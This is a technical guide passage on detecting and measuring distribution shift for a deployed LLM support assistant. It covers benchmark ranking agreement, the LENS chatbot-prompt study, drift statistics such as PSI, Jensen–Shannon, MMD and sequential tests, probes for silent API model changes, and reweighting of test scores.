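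In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put roughly three-quarters of all pairs of models in the same order. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly better, at 0.55. When they first fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data, the average rose to 0.76. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each model's training happened to prepare it for a given test. The higher average is encouraging for a company that plans to fine-tune, but 0.52 is the relevant figure for a company that uses a model without fine-tuning it.

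Model rankings hold up better on variants of the old test items than on different tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks, reworked versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks that also need commonsense reasoning. Three of the four reworked versions largely kept the original ranking. On the other tasks, models moved by six places on average, and the three best models on a benchmark were seldom the three best on a task. Some of the task sets were very small, one with 31 items, so part of this movement may be noise. Similarly, in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), rankings on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K agreed with those on a close variant, GSM-plus-mini, but not with those on MathQA.

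One OOD test set cannot stand in for another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets for the same task. One model scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also compared each score with the one predicted from the model's performance on familiar data. Depending on the model, doing better than predicted on one dataset sometimes went with doing better than predicted on another, and sometimes with doing worse. They studied only this task and fine-tuned on at most 128 examples, so the result may not hold more widely.

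For the support assistant, this evidence favours spending most of the effort on new tasks. Reworded billing questions can help the team measure how much typos hurt performance, but they will rarely change which model it chooses.

### Prompts from other months, users and regions

The studies above all use benchmarks. Seegmiller and Preum built OOD sets from what people really typed, in a study design they call LENS. They took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, and kept only the first prompt and the first reply in each. They split the data in three ways:

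- By time, into 12 equal batches that they call months.
- By user group, according to how early an IP address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day. This gave eight usable groups.
- By region, using nine cities and states, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers paired training data from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings: 64 over time, 56 between user groups and 72 between regions. They fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on each of the 27 training sets, making 81 models.

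The researchers then compared each model with an "oracle" trained from the same base model on the same amount of data. The oracle's data came from the same group or region as the test prompts, or from all months up to and including the test month. Both models answered 100 test prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. A model's loss rate is the share of these comparisons that its oracle won.

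The researchers mainly used MAUVE to measure how far apart the training and test prompts were. Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare machine-written with human-written text.

1. A model turns each text into a list of numbers. Seegmiller and Preum used the language model under study for this.
2. An algorithm sorts the texts from both collections into groups with similar numbers. The share of each collection that falls into each group gives two histograms, P and Q.
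3. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the two are blended into R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R), measures how poorly the blend describes P, and KL(Q‖R) does the same for Q.
4. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c KL(P‖R)), where c is a fixed constant. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

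Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with no overlap score close to 0, so a low MAUVE means a large shift.

| Split | Average MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples of WildChat prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96. The average loss rate over all settings was 73%. (In places, the paper gives the figure for user groups as 88%.)

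The 73% loss rate means that the models lost 73% of the contests, not that they got 73% worse or answered 73% of the prompts wrongly. A model that gives a slightly less helpful answer every time loses every contest, even if all its answers are correct. A loss rate therefore can't provide a pass rate for the support assistant's formula.

Two models trained on random samples of the same prompts should beat each other about equally often, so the model trained on earlier months was at a modest disadvantage, losing 44% of contests and winning 37%. The gap is small partly because the oracle's training data also included those months. In the comparisons across user groups and regions, the oracle's data did not include its opponent's, and the oracle won almost every contest that wasn't a tie.

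That result is surprisingly lopsided for user groups, given that their prompts were more similar, as measured by MAUVE, than prompts from different months. One possible reason is that, as the researchers noticed, heavy users often sent variations of the same prompt. Exact duplicates were removed and the test prompts were kept out of the oracle's training data, but one user's variations of a prompt could still have ended up in both the test set and the training data. Language may explain part of the regional gap, since the Paris data, which were supposed to be in English, include a prompt in French.

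Within a given split, MAUVE was more informative. As the delay between training and test data grew, MAUVE tended to fall and the loss rate tended to rise. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo did comparatively well on prompts from California, with a MAUVE of 0.54 and a loss rate of 77%. But you can't tell from MAUVE alone whether a shift does harm. When the support assistant's mix of three task types moves from 60/30/10 to 40/30/30, the overall pass rate falls by seven points, yet MAUVE is about 0.93, calculated with the task types as the groups and the usual constant of 5. That score isn't comparable with those in the table, which use much finer groups.

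The researchers also read 90 pairs of prompts chosen to highlight the contrasts. Later prompts tended to be longer and less casual than earlier ones, and to include formatting instructions. This suggests that splitting test data by time could be useful even when the subject stays the same, because people may learn to ask for more.

LENS covers only the first prompts of English conversations on one free chat service, so it leaves out follow-up questions, which make up much of a support conversation. The models tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters, well below the largest commercial ones, and a single judge model decided every contest. A company that uses a large general-purpose model without fine-tuning has no reason to expect a loss rate near 87%, but it still has reason to test new user groups separately, even when their requests look familiar.

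### A small OOD set for the support assistant

The support assistant's team could start by listing the task types missing from its suite and writing 30 items for each. It could also decide in advance what share of traffic each type must reach before the team adds it to the main suite.

| New task type | Why the team expects it | Source of the 30 items | Joins the main suite at |
|---|---|---|---|
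| Drafting contract amendments | Customers already email such requests to the sales staff | Staff rewrite old emails with invented names and terms | 1% of requests |
| Setting up a new router | The product goes on sale in spring | Technicians write them from the draft manual | 3% of requests |

Thirty items give only a rough estimate. If the assistant passes 18 of the 30 amendment items, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. Even if it passed all 30, its true failure rate could be nearly 10%. In the earlier example, where amendments made up 10% of traffic, a result of 18 out of 30 would still narrow the possible range of the overall pass rate from ten points to about three (78.9% to 82.2%), assuming that the other pass rates are accurate and the items resemble what customers will send.

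The thresholds come from the same arithmetic. The interval is about 33 points wide, so a task with 3% of the traffic adds about one point of uncertainty to the overall pass rate. If the team can accept one point per task, 3% is a sensible threshold for writing more than 30 items. The threshold for amendments is lower because a wrong liability clause can cost far more than a wrong instruction for a router. If a single error on a task could do serious damage, the team may want a full set before letting the assistant attempt it.

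It helps to set these numbers before anyone sees a result. A team that already knows the assistant passed only 12 of 30 has a motive to decide that the task is still too rare to count.

To see when a task reaches its threshold, the team should add a category for it to the classifier's list now. It also needs a large enough sample. For a measured share of 3%, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points with 400 requests and about 0.9 with 1,500. For the 1% threshold, the team could pool a month of samples.

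The 30 items should be 30 different requests. Ten requests in three wordings each would give less information, because the assistant will tend to pass or fail all three versions together. A few items should leave out something essential, such as the date an amendment takes effect, so that the right response is to ask for it. Someone other than the writer should answer every item before the assistant does, to expose unclear questions and wrong answer keys.

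Finally, the team should record who has read the failures. If the person who writes the system prompt changes it to fix the 12 failed amendment items, a second run on the same items will probably overstate the improvement. The team can still use the old items to check that the fixes work, but it needs new ones to estimate the improvement fairly.

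## Detecting that traffic has moved away from the test set

Task shares measured from samples vary a little from week to week, even when customers' behaviour stays the same. To detect a shift, a team has to separate this noise from real change and then judge how large the change is. It is worth comparing new traffic with both a reference window and the evaluation suite, and the same calculations work for each. If the share of contract questions sent to the support assistant rose by one percentage point a month and billing's fell by the same amount, each month would look almost like the one before, but after 20 months the mix would have gone from 60/30/10 to 40/30/30 and the suite would be badly out of date.

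Some suites contain equal numbers of items for each task so that rare tasks get reliable scores. Because these item counts were not chosen to match the traffic, the team should instead compare each task's share of traffic with its weight wₖ in the overall score.

### Measuring a change in task shares

The chi-square test compares the observed count Oₖ in each category with the count Eₖ that the old shares predict:

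χ² = Σ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / Eₖ

With three categories and no real change, χ² exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. Suppose the support assistant's team labels 100 new requests and finds 40 about billing, 30 about troubleshooting and 30 about contracts. Under the old shares, the expected counts are 60, 30 and 10, so χ² is 400/60 + 0 + 400/10 = 46.7. If the mix had not changed, fewer than one sample in a million would give a value that high. This version of the test treats the old shares as exactly known, which is reasonable if they come from a much larger sample. If the two windows are similar in size, the team should calculate the expected counts from both windows combined.

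Because χ² grows with the number of requests, it doesn't measure how far apart two mixes are. Banks use the population stability index for that purpose, to check whether current customers resemble those on whom they built a credit-scoring model. With old shares qₖ and new shares pₖ:

PSI = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) ln(pₖ/qₖ)

For the support assistant, billing contributes 0.08, troubleshooting 0 and contracts 0.22, for a total of 0.30. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, quote the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2.

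Neither limit accounts for the sample size or the number of categories. With 30 equally common categories and 400 requests in each window, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.15. A team can set a better threshold by simulation, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. The team draws thousands of artificial samples from the old shares, each as large as the real one, calculates the index for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. The same procedure works for other distances.

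Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each mix with the average of the two, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 bits for identical mixes to 1 bit for mixes with no category in common. For the support assistant, the average mix is 50/30/20 and the divergence is 0.052 bits. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.229. At Microsoft, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues use this distance to compare production traffic with test sets (*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, 2026). They chose it because it rises sharply when a category common on one side is missing from the other. Their classifier labels sessions on 21 dimensions, including intent, subject and formality, and the system totals the labels daily.

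### Significance and size

Suppose the support assistant's mix moves only from 60/30/10 to 58/30/12. The overall pass rate falls from 90% to 89.3%. The team needs about 2,060 new requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this move at the 5% significance level. This is fewer than the 3,800 per period given earlier for the same rise in contract questions, mainly because this calculation treats the old shares as exactly known. With a million requests, the move would be highly statistically significant, but the pass rate would still have dropped by only 0.7 points.

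| Measure | Move to 40/30/30 | Move to 58/30/12 |
|---|---|---|
| χ² with 1,000 requests | 467 | 4.7 |
| χ² with 1,000,000 requests | 466,667 | 4,667 |
| Population stability index | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.052 bits | 0.0008 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.229 | 0.028 |
| Change in overall pass rate | −7 points | −0.7 points |

Banks have the same problem because a large bank may score millions of customers a month. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few practitioners would call the population unstable. They suggest measures that don't grow with sample size, such as the overlap Σ min(pₖ, qₖ), which a manager can understand without knowing statistics. The overlap is 80% for the support assistant's large move and 98% for the small one.

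None of these distances accounts for differences in pass rate between categories. If 20 points of traffic moved from billing to troubleshooting, the stability index would be 0.18, but the overall pass rate would fall by only one point. It therefore makes sense to base the alarm threshold on the tasks' pass rates. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from billing to contract questions lowers the support assistant's overall pass rate by 0.35 points. A team that can accept a one-point drop could set the alarm to go off when contract questions reach 13% of traffic, and use the general distances to watch for changes it hasn't anticipated.

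### Comparing the text of requests

Task shares don't reveal a change within a category, such as a move from notice periods to liability clauses. A team can detect such a change by comparing the requests' embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to group similar texts.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity score for two embeddings x and y. The usual choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ is often the median distance between texts. Then:

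MMD² = average similarity within the old window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If these averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46, MMD² is 0.10. Without a shift, it should be close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the team pools the requests, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Requests from one conversation should stay together in the shuffle, or the test will underestimate the noise. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size, and two windows of 1,000 requests each contain about two million pairs.

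The classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell old requests from new ones. The team labels each request "old" or "new", trains a classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two windows are equal in size and alike, accuracy should be about 50%. With 200 held-out requests, an accuracy of 57% is statistically significant. A classifier that used only the task type would reach at most 60% after the move to 40/30/30. After the move to 58/30/12, it would reach at most 51%, and distinguishing that from guessing would take about 20,000 held-out requests.

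The test is therefore a poor choice for detecting small changes in the task mix, but it has the advantage of ranking requests by how confidently the classifier labels them as new, so a person can read the ones at the top. If those requests are distinguished only by trivial details, such as this month's date or a new email footer, the team should remove those details and run the test again.

### *Failing Loudly* and later work on language

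*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) is a well-known comparison of such tests. It used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. The researchers altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, modifying them to fool a classifier, or removing some of the images in one class. Each detector then tested, at the 5% level, whether the distribution had changed, using between 10 and 10,000 test images.

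| Detector | Shifts detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on a classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-square test on the classifier's chosen labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained neural network | 43% | 61% | Not run |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test in the top row measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The researchers ran one test for each of the ten classes and corrected for the number of tests. This detector found 54% of large shifts with 20 images and 57% of medium shifts with 500, but it needed 10,000 images to find 54% of small shifts.

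The method may work well because a trained classifier reduces hundreds or thousands of pixel values to ten numbers that preserve most of the differences between classes, whereas kernel tests such as MMD lose power when there are many dimensions. Lipton and colleagues had already shown that, under label shift and a mild condition on the classifier's errors, any change in the inputs also changes the distribution of its outputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method worked well on other kinds of shift too. It also worked better with the classifier's probabilities than with its labels alone, which would record an image rated 55% cat and 45% dog simply as a cat. If the support assistant's task classifier provides probabilities, the team should store them along with the labels.

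The experiments used artificial changes to images, and the researchers left language and continuous streams to later work. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied the KS test to the scores of four classifiers that rate how harmful a prompt is. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of another kind, mostly harmful. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference. It eventually raised an alarm after the shift in all 800 runs, and in 694 of them it raised no false alarm, either before the shift or on a paired stream that had no shift. With windows of 100 scores, it detected the shift after about 40 prompts on average.

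These results support testing a classifier's outputs on text as well, but the task was easy because changing from harmless to mostly harmful prompts shifts a harmfulness score about as much as possible. MMD on embeddings detected the shift in all 120 streams on which Leong tried it, using the first 100 shifted prompts, so the earlier ranking of methods may not hold for text.

One monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A company should therefore set thresholds on its own ordinary traffic, even if the software comes with defaults.

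Shifts that affect only a small part of the traffic are also hard to detect. In a simulation, the KS test with 100-score windows reached 80% detection only when a fifth of the prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations instead of starting afresh with each window, reached the same detection rate when only 4% were, after about 930 prompts. But on mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

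Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, can miss a shift in traffic, though it should take little extra computation because the model itself can supply it. Seegmiller and Preum tested it on real chatbot prompts, with 1,000 on each side of every comparison. Its values were close to those for random splits, even where MAUVE showed a clear shift. They suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard to predict.

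### Choosing the reference window

The size of the reference window limits what any test can detect. If the old contract share comes from 400 requests, its margin of error is about 3 points either way, and no amount of new traffic can reliably establish a two-point rise. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves that a fixed-size reference limits every test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution in this way.

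Reference size can matter more than the choice of test. In one of Leong's comparisons, the KS test detected 4 of 10 gradual shifts, while a sequential test detected all 10. But the KS test used only 100 reference scores, while the sequential test used an average of 500. With the same 500 scores, the KS test also detected all 10, and did so sooner.

Some monitors keep adding new traffic to the reference. Kuang and Xia point out that after a shift, the reference then fills up with shifted traffic and the evidence weakens. A rolling reference, such as the previous month's traffic, can also miss a slow shift. If contract questions' share of traffic grows by one percentage point a month, the first month's stability index is about 0.001, too low for any sensible threshold to catch. A frozen reference avoids these problems, but repeated comparisons with the same old sample are not independent, so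 methods that assume independence no longer apply. Kuang and Xia derive a test that accounts for the dependence. Leong froze the reference in the experiments but recommends a rolling one for long deployments, because harmless drift could keep setting off the alarm if the reference were frozen.

The support assistant's team could use both a frozen reference from the last revision of the suite, which would reveal slow change, and a recent one, which would help show when a sudden change happened. The earlier precautions against weekly and yearly cycles apply to both.

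The team can also use past traffic to set the alarm threshold, by calculating the distance between many pairs of ordinary weeks and choosing a value just above the usual range. This accounts for things that textbook formulas leave out, such as the similarity between requests in the same conversation. However, one year provides only about 50 pairs of consecutive weeks, so the top of the range depends on two or three of them. Leong used 50 trial streams to set thresholds that should have produced false alarms about 3% of the time, but the actual rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%.

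### False alarms from repeated testing

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons on average. If a team runs an independent test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

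While monitoring judge models, Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation produced false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 supposed detections came before the change.

If the team knows how many tests it will run, it can divide the significance level by that number. With 52 weekly tests, each would use a level of about 0.1%. This makes the team less likely to notice small shifts, and it doesn't account for the extra tests when someone checks the dashboard every morning.

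Sequential tests allow the data to be checked any number of times. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) gives one for category counts. It works like a series of bets against the old shares. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each request, spreads all the money over the task types according to a forecast. Suppose the old shares were 10% for contracts and 60% for billing. If the gambler puts 15% on contracts and the next request is about a contract, the money is multiplied by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. If the gambler puts 55% on billing and a billing question arrives, the money is multiplied by 0.55/0.60 ≈ 0.92.

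In the sequential test, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on the category of each request, at odds that are fair if the old category shares still hold. The bets follow a forecast that is updated after every request. After n requests, of which nₖ belong to category k, the forecast for that category is (αₖ + nₖ)/(Σα + n), where the αₖ are starting values that represent the initial guess. If the old shares still hold, the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every request and raise the alarm at 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs. In simulations with no real change, a repeated chi-square test raised 654 false alarms and the sequential test raised 37.

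If the shares have changed, the logarithm of the gambler's money eventually grows at a steady average rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new shares from the old. For the support assistant's move to 40/30/30, this rate is 0.167 per request, and a few dozen requests will usually be enough to detect the change. For the move to 58/30/12, the rate is 0.0022, so detection takes far longer.

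The 5% guarantee holds only if requests are independent and the old shares are exactly right, and real traffic meets neither condition. Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's, so a test that runs long enough will raise an alarm over an ordinary weekly cycle. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes this kind of failure on real streams of forecasts, where one family of sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting how often the installed monitor raises alarms on clean data and publishing that count alongside any theoretical guarantee. It also found that the damage came from the automatic response to alarms, which is a good reason to have a person look at the requests before anything changes.

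Sequential tests are more useful when they allow a margin for harmless change. Lindon and Malek also give confidence intervals for each share, and these remain valid every time the data is checked. The support assistant's team could raise the alarm only when the whole interval for contract questions lies above 13%. A share that varies between 9% and 12% would then rarely trigger the alarm, but a rise to 30% soon would. The team could add a separate alarm for a rise in the failure rate of sampled answers.

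### Tasks that were not there before

A new task starts as a small share of traffic. If it makes up 1% of traffic, the chance that a sample of n independent requests misses it is 0.99ⁿ, so the team must sample 299 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance of seeing it at least five times takes 913 requests. If the task makes up only 0.1% of traffic, a 95% chance of seeing it even once takes 2,995. These figures assume that someone recognises the request as new. Suppose the new task is drafting contract amendments, it makes up 1% of traffic, and the classifier labels half of these requests "contract questions" and half "other". The team must then sample 598 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one in "other".

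The population stability index becomes infinite when a category is present in only one window. Replacing the zero with a tiny share avoids this, but the result then depends on the share chosen. For a new task with 1% of traffic, the index is 0.046 if the team substitutes 0.01%, and 0.092 if it substitutes 0.0001%. Neither value counts as a substantial change under the rule of thumb. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite without a replacement. For the same new task, it is 0.005 bits, about six times the value for the move to 58/30/12.

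Tests on whole windows of text are less good at finding a rare task. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the images, their best detector found 54% of the shifts with 1,000 images, and they suggested looking for individual outliers instead. The support assistant's team could measure how far each new request's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in the reference window, then read the 50 most distant requests every week. Many will be spam or typing errors, but a few similar requests among them are enough to justify a new category.

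### Ruling out a silent model change

A model may have caused an apparent change in traffic. If the task classifier is a language model rented from a provider, an update can change the labels it assigns to the same requests. The assistant's model can also affect traffic, because customers respond to its answers. If it starts giving vague replies about contracts, customers will send more follow-up questions, and the share of contract requests will rise even though no more customers have contract problems.

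The team can detect such changes by sending a fixed set of probe prompts to the model at regular intervals, with the same settings, and comparing the results. Customers don't influence these prompts, so a lasting change in the results must come from the model or the equipment that runs it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published in December 2025, describes a very cheap version. The probe is the single letter "x", and the model returns one token. Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests. The method therefore compares averages:

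1. Send the probe several times in each period and record the log probabilities.
2. For each token, calculate the average in each period and take the absolute difference.
3. Average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the results between the two periods many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference this large.

Log-probability tracking was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights or removing some of the weights. A detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, $332 and $146 respectively. Log-probability tracking could often detect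 a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but did much less well with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes far smaller changes to the model.

When the researchers monitored commercial models, they reported a change only if the difference was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A team could set a similar pair of conditions for task shares to avoid alarms about real but tiny differences.

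Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it may miss a change that affects only the length of replies, because it uses only the first token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also studies cheap tests that an ordinary customer can run without special access. Without log probabilities, the support assistant's team can repeat a few dozen fixed questions and compare the answers, though this costs more. The team should send some of the questions through the finished product, since those sent directly to the provider won't detect changes to the company's own system prompt.

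If the probe results stay steady while the task shares move, customers have probably changed what they ask. If both move on the same day, the team should rerun the classifier on an old sample, as it would after a rise in "other". The team should also compare shares by conversation and by request, since extra follow-up questions about contracts raise the contract share of requests without adding conversations.

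## Finding out whether a shift lowers performance

Tests on inputs alone can show that customers are asking for different things, but not whether the assistant answers more of them wrongly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only over harmful ones. By their definition, a shift is harmful if

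new failure rate > old failure rate + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the team sets in advance. Suppose the support assistant's team can accept one extra point of failures. The move to 40/30/30 is then harmful, because failures rise from 10% to 17%. The move to 58/30/12 raises them only to 10.7%, so the team can ignore it.

The new failure rate is hard to measure because live requests arrive without correct answers, and published figures such as the LENS loss rates can't replace a measurement. The team has four main options, listed from cheapest to most expensive.

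| Method | What it needs | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight existing scores | Old test results and current task shares | Requests that changed within a task, tasks with no test items |
| Estimate without labels | The model's outputs, often a second model | Confident mistakes, differences that the estimator can't observe |
| Grade live answers with a judge model | A judge and a few hundred human grades | Judge errors that vary by task |
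| Grade live answers with people | Staff time | Small samples, disagreement between graders |

### Reweighting existing scores

Importance weighting assigns each test item a weight so that the weighted suite matches the current task mix. The weight is the task's share of current traffic divided by its share of the suite. For example, the support assistant's suite might have 300 items in the old 60/30/10 proportions.

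| Task type | Items | Passed | Weight per item | Weighted items | Share of the estimate's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 180 | 171 | 0.67 | 120 | 5% |
| Troubleshooting | 90 | 81 | 1 | 90 | 11% |
| Contract | 30 | 18 | 3 | 90 | 84% |

The weighted passes are 114, 81 and 54, which makes 249 out of 300, or 83%. The team gets this estimate without running the model again, but it is less precise than the old score. If nₖ is the number of items for task k, the standard error of the overall pass rate is

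√(Σ wₖ² sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ)

This gives 90% with the old shares (standard error 1.6 points) and 83% with the new shares (standard error 2.9 points). The 30 contract items cause most of the error, because each now counts three times and their results vary most. Doubling the number of billing items would lower the standard error by less than 0.1 points, so the team would do better to add contract items.

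The effective sample size is a common summary of this loss of precision. It equals (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ², where vᵢ is the weight of item i, which here gives 300²/440, or about 205. This estimate is too high because the formula assumes all items are equally noisy, which is not the case here. A new suite in the 40/30/30 proportions would need only about 140 items to match the 2.9-point standard error.

The drop from 90% has a standard error of 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 3 to 11 points. The interval for the new pass rate alone, about 77% to 89%, understates the evidence for a drop because it ignores that the same items produce both scores. Much of the error cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. Uncertainty about the task shares matters less. If they come from a sample of 400 requests, the standard error of the new pass rate rises only from 2.9 to 3.0 points.

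Weighting can't help with a task that has no items in the test suite. If requests to draft contract amendments make up 10% of traffic and 0% of the suite, their weight would be 10 divided by 0. This violates a condition known as overlap, which Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) state in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*: any text that can occur in the new data must also have had some chance of occurring in the old. A dashboard that leaves out the amendments and rescales the other shares would still report 83%, which amounts to assuming that the assistant passes 83% of amendments too. The overall rate could be anywhere from 74.7% to 84.7%, as calculated earlier.

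Reweighting also assumes that each task is as hard as it used to be, which is false if contract customers have moved from notice periods to liability clauses.

### Testing for an adverse shift

Some methods look for signs of a harmful shift in the new requests, without anyone grading the answers. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes one such test, called D-SOS. It starts from the assumption that the new data are not substantively worse than the old, which is weaker than an ordinary two-sample test's assumption that both have the same distribution. Non-inferiority trials in medicine are similar in that they check that a new treatment is no worse than an old one.

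1. Give every old and new observation an outlier score, where higher means worse. The score can come from the distance to other data, the model's uncertainty or its prediction errors.
2. At many different thresholds, compare the fractions of old and new observations that score above the threshold.
3. Combine these comparisons into an AUC (here, the chance that a new observation scores higher than an old one), weighted so that the highest scores count most.
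4. Raise an alarm only if the result is higher than chance would explain. A move towards lower scores never raises one.

Kamulete illustrates the test on the iris dataset, where the task is to identify a flower's species from four measurements. In a random split, a classifier could tell the two parts apart (p ≈ 0.004), but scores based on prediction errors and uncertainty showed no sign of harm. When the test set contained only the most typical flowers, a score based on how unusual each flower was showed no sign of harm, but the scores based on errors and uncertainty did, because two species overlap among the typical flowers and are hard to tell apart.

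The shifts the test can detect therefore depend on the score. Contract questions are not unusual for the support assistant, so a test that scores requests by embedding distance could miss a large increase in them. If the team scores each request by its task's failure rate in the suite (5%, 10% or 40%), an increase in contract questions counts as adverse, but an increase in billing questions doesn't.

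Podkopaev and Ramdas object that D-SOS assesses harm by outlier scores rather than by a measured drop in performance. They also object that it is a one-off test, so a team that repeats it every week will accumulate false alarms.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Label-free estimators go further than D-SOS by estimating the model's accuracy. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its predictions, but models often remain confident when they are wrong about unfamiliar input. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method for image classifiers that combines the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a model trained on a broad range of images and captions.

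1. Rescale CLIP's probabilities until they are as close as possible to the classifier's, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.
2. For each image, blend the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model.
3. Score the image by how well the classifier's probabilities agree with the blend.
4. On old images with known labels, find the cutoff that puts the same share of images below it as the classifier gets wrong. The share of new images below that cutoff is the estimated error rate.

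Across 18 datasets, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method and 12.30 for average confidence. FRAP was the most accurate on six of the 18. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was off by 2.1 points. On handwritten digits, it was off by 12.4, while a method that uses only changes in the classifier's confidence was off by 2.0. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.10 points, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the classifier and the cutoff rather than from CLIP.

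Such estimators cost little, give a figure the same day and can cover all the traffic. They can help a team decide which of 20 traffic segments to grade first. But an average error of 6.5 points is almost as large as the support assistant's drop from 90% to 83%. Li and colleagues also leave language to future work. For the support assistant, the nearest equivalent would be to have a second model answer the same requests and measure how often the answers match, but both models may give the same wrong notice period.

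### Variables missing from the estimate

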